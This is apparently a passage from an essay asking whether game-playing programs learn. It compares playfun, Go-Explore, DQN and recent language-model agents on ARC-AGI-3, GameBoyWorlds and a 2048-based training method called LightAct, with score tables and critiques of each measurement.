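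The reply works well for Go-Explore, but it wouldn't help playfun, which has only the first stage. Both programs use restarts to find a sequence that works, but only Go-Explore turns the sequence into a policy that can play without restarts.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet criticised judging AI by skill alone, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account the knowledge it started with, how much experience it used and how unfamiliar the new situations were.

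By this standard, BisqBot's progress through several worlds is better evidence of its programmer's ability than of the program's. Go-Explore's record on Montezuma's Revenge also depended heavily on knowledge of the game that its designers wrote in by hand. Without that knowledge, it averaged about 43,000 points, a fifteenth as many. Learnfun needs only a minute of play, but it works only in games that suit its built-in assumption about rising numbers.

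Playfun's efficiency depends on whether its simulated frames count as experience. It simulates about 680,000 frames to choose ten, so 1,000 frames of play require roughly 68 million. At the console's normal speed, that is 13 days of practice for 16 seconds of play. DQN, in its best-known experiments, trained on about 38 days of play per game, and the resulting policy could then play without further practice. If playfun's simulated frames count as thinking, like a chess player considering moves without making them, it used only 16 seconds of real play and looks extremely efficient.

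### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark on which Skoutnev and colleagues tested Twin. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, one of which undoes the last move. It isn't told what the objects do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player discovered in the earlier ones. Reasoning and calculation don't count against the score, but every move in the real game does. The score compares the agent with people playing the game for the first time.

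Unlike learnfun, the agent has no recording of a competent player, but it does find out when it has completed a level.

In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 achieved its score using OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

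ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two such setups for an earlier model. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one move to the next, compressed when the record gets long. The model's weights are the same in both.

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
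| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar pattern. It scored 7.8% in an official setup that discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the improvement over that score to keeping the reasoning and compressing old material.

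This is close to a direct test of Mitchell's definition. The model that keeps more of its experience of a game plays that game better, even though training has stopped. Some of the difference may arise because the model doesn't have to work out the same plan again at every move, which is more like avoiding interruptions than learning. But later levels depend on rules from earlier ones, so a model that retained nothing would have to rediscover them.

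Sometimes we can inspect the knowledge a model has acquired. In a third setup, which let Astra run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game, then one with rules for combat and another that predicted how patrols would move. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program and plan inside it. Their 99% somewhat overstates the result, because when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a second model and kept the better score.

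*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, but the agent writes down the rules and uses them on the next level. This counts as learning unless learning is defined as a change to a network's weights.

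Playfun's futures are also temporary, but they are inputs for one particular moment, while a rule such as "patrols turn round at walls" can apply to a level the agent has never seen.

### Five kinds of program

The two criteria give different answers for the programs discussed so far:

| Program | What experience changes | Does performance improve with experience? | How efficiently does it acquire skill? |
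|---|---|---|---|
| Learnfun | Orderings and their weights | Yes, at judging progress, though only against having no recording | Needs a minute of play and a strong built-in assumption |
| Playfun | Futures and motif weights, during one run | Only from the same exact start, by replaying saved inputs | Very poorly, if simulated play counts |
| Search on a hand-written goal, such as BisqBot | The current plan | No lasting improvement | The programmer supplies the goal |
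| Trained network policy, such as DQN | The network's weights | Yes, including under sticky controls | Poorly, after weeks of play |
| Model that adapts only in its context, such as GPT-6 Astra | Notes and stored reasoning | Yes, within a game | In few moves, but after enormous earlier training |

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could finish. The comparison is less clear by Chollet's full standard, which also takes into account each player's prior knowledge and experience. The benchmark's designers tried to control for this by avoiding words, numbers and resemblances to existing games, but they couldn't give a person and a language model the same background.

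### Practising without a score

ARC-AGI-3 gives a single score for finding the goal and reaching it. GameBoyWorlds separates the two by stating each test task in words, such as "Activate the switch using a bomb". Ashok and colleagues first let an agent explore one game from each of five series, with no demonstrations, instructions or rewards. They then test it on tasks in that game and in another from the same series. Their main measure is how much the agent improves after exploring, which is almost exactly Mitchell's criterion.

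They tried three ways for an open model, Gemma-4-31B, to learn from its own play:

- *Predicting the next screen.* The agent learned a model of the game and used it to compare possible inputs. Average task completion fell by 3.4%.
- *Practising tasks of its own.* The agent proposed tasks, attempted them, judged whether it had succeeded and trained on the successes. Completion fell from 40.7% to 22.6%.
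- *Writing a guide.* A separate learner looked for unfamiliar screens, and the model wrote advice based on the most surprising stretches of play. Completion rose from 40.7% to 41.5%.

The average gain from the guides was small, but their effect varied widely between games. Completion rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket, a game the agent hadn't practised, but fell by more than a quarter in one of the Deja Vu detective games.

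Ashok and colleagues suspect that the second method failed so badly because the agent couldn't tell when it had completed a task, and so trained on its own failures. A program that practises without a score needs a reliable way to recognise success, so it still faces the problem of inferring a goal, even if it is told the goal in the final test.

In a second part of the benchmark, agents play whole games. In Pokémon Red, the agent planned on the first frame to leave town and trigger a scene with Professor Oak, and it soon had its first Pokémon. In Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game with a new map, the same agent went from house to house and never looked in the neighbouring town, where the professor was. Leading models' knowledge covered nearly all the steps for finishing the official games but less than 30% of those for the fan-made ones. Much of the agent's apparent skill in Pokémon Red therefore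 came from knowledge the model had before it started playing.

Ashok and colleagues attribute the much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 to its simpler games, where the whole situation is visible. The difference between models may matter as much, because the team ran the full playthroughs with Gemini 3.6 Flash and the practice methods with Gemma, not with any of the models that score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

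### From one game to others

In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the advantage a child has over Murphy's programs. They trained models on one game, the number puzzle 2048, and measured their play across 34 games.

Their method, LightAct, starts much as playfun does. It restores a saved position, tries each possible move and lets a fixed copy of the model play on, for ten decisions in all. It does this four times per move and averages the gain in score, Q. The reward for move a is then

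r(a) = (Q(a) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the averages for the worst and best moves in that position. In one position, sliding the tiles left or right earned 24 points at once. After ten decisions, right had gained an average of 144 points and left only 67, so right got a reward of 1 and left got 0.33.

LightAct then does what playfun never does, and trains the model to choose the better moves directly from the screen. With 1,024 positions from 2048, average progress towards the goals of 170 tasks rose at all three model sizes:

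| Model size | Progress before | Progress after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| 9 billion parameters | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

Novice human players reached 64.1% progress and completed 55.3% of the tasks. The models' instructions included the rules and goal of every game, such as reaching the flagpole in Super Mario Bros., so these results measure skill rather than the ability to find the goal.

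This is learning by Mitchell's definition, and it extends well beyond the game the models trained on. It is less clear what they learned. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model made only 8.2% progress in running games, while the smaller model made 28.4%. The larger model is unlikely to understand running games that much worse, so it may have been giving invalid answers or repeating useless moves. Training on 2048 would correct both faults, since neither an invalid answer nor a slide that moves no tiles earns anything. Training the smallest model on Tetris raised its progress in arcade games about as much as training it on 2048 did, which also suggests the models learned general habits.

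Training another model on the same positions, but with the rewards shuffled among the moves, would help to settle this. That model would still learn to give valid answers, but not which moves are good. If the model trained with the correct rewards improved more, that would be better evidence that experience of 2048 teaches a model to choose well in other games.

Playfun already produces most of the data that this kind of training needs. It scores its candidate moves in every round, then throws the scores away. A network trained on those scores could play Mario without save states, and an experimenter could measure whether it got further after more practice.
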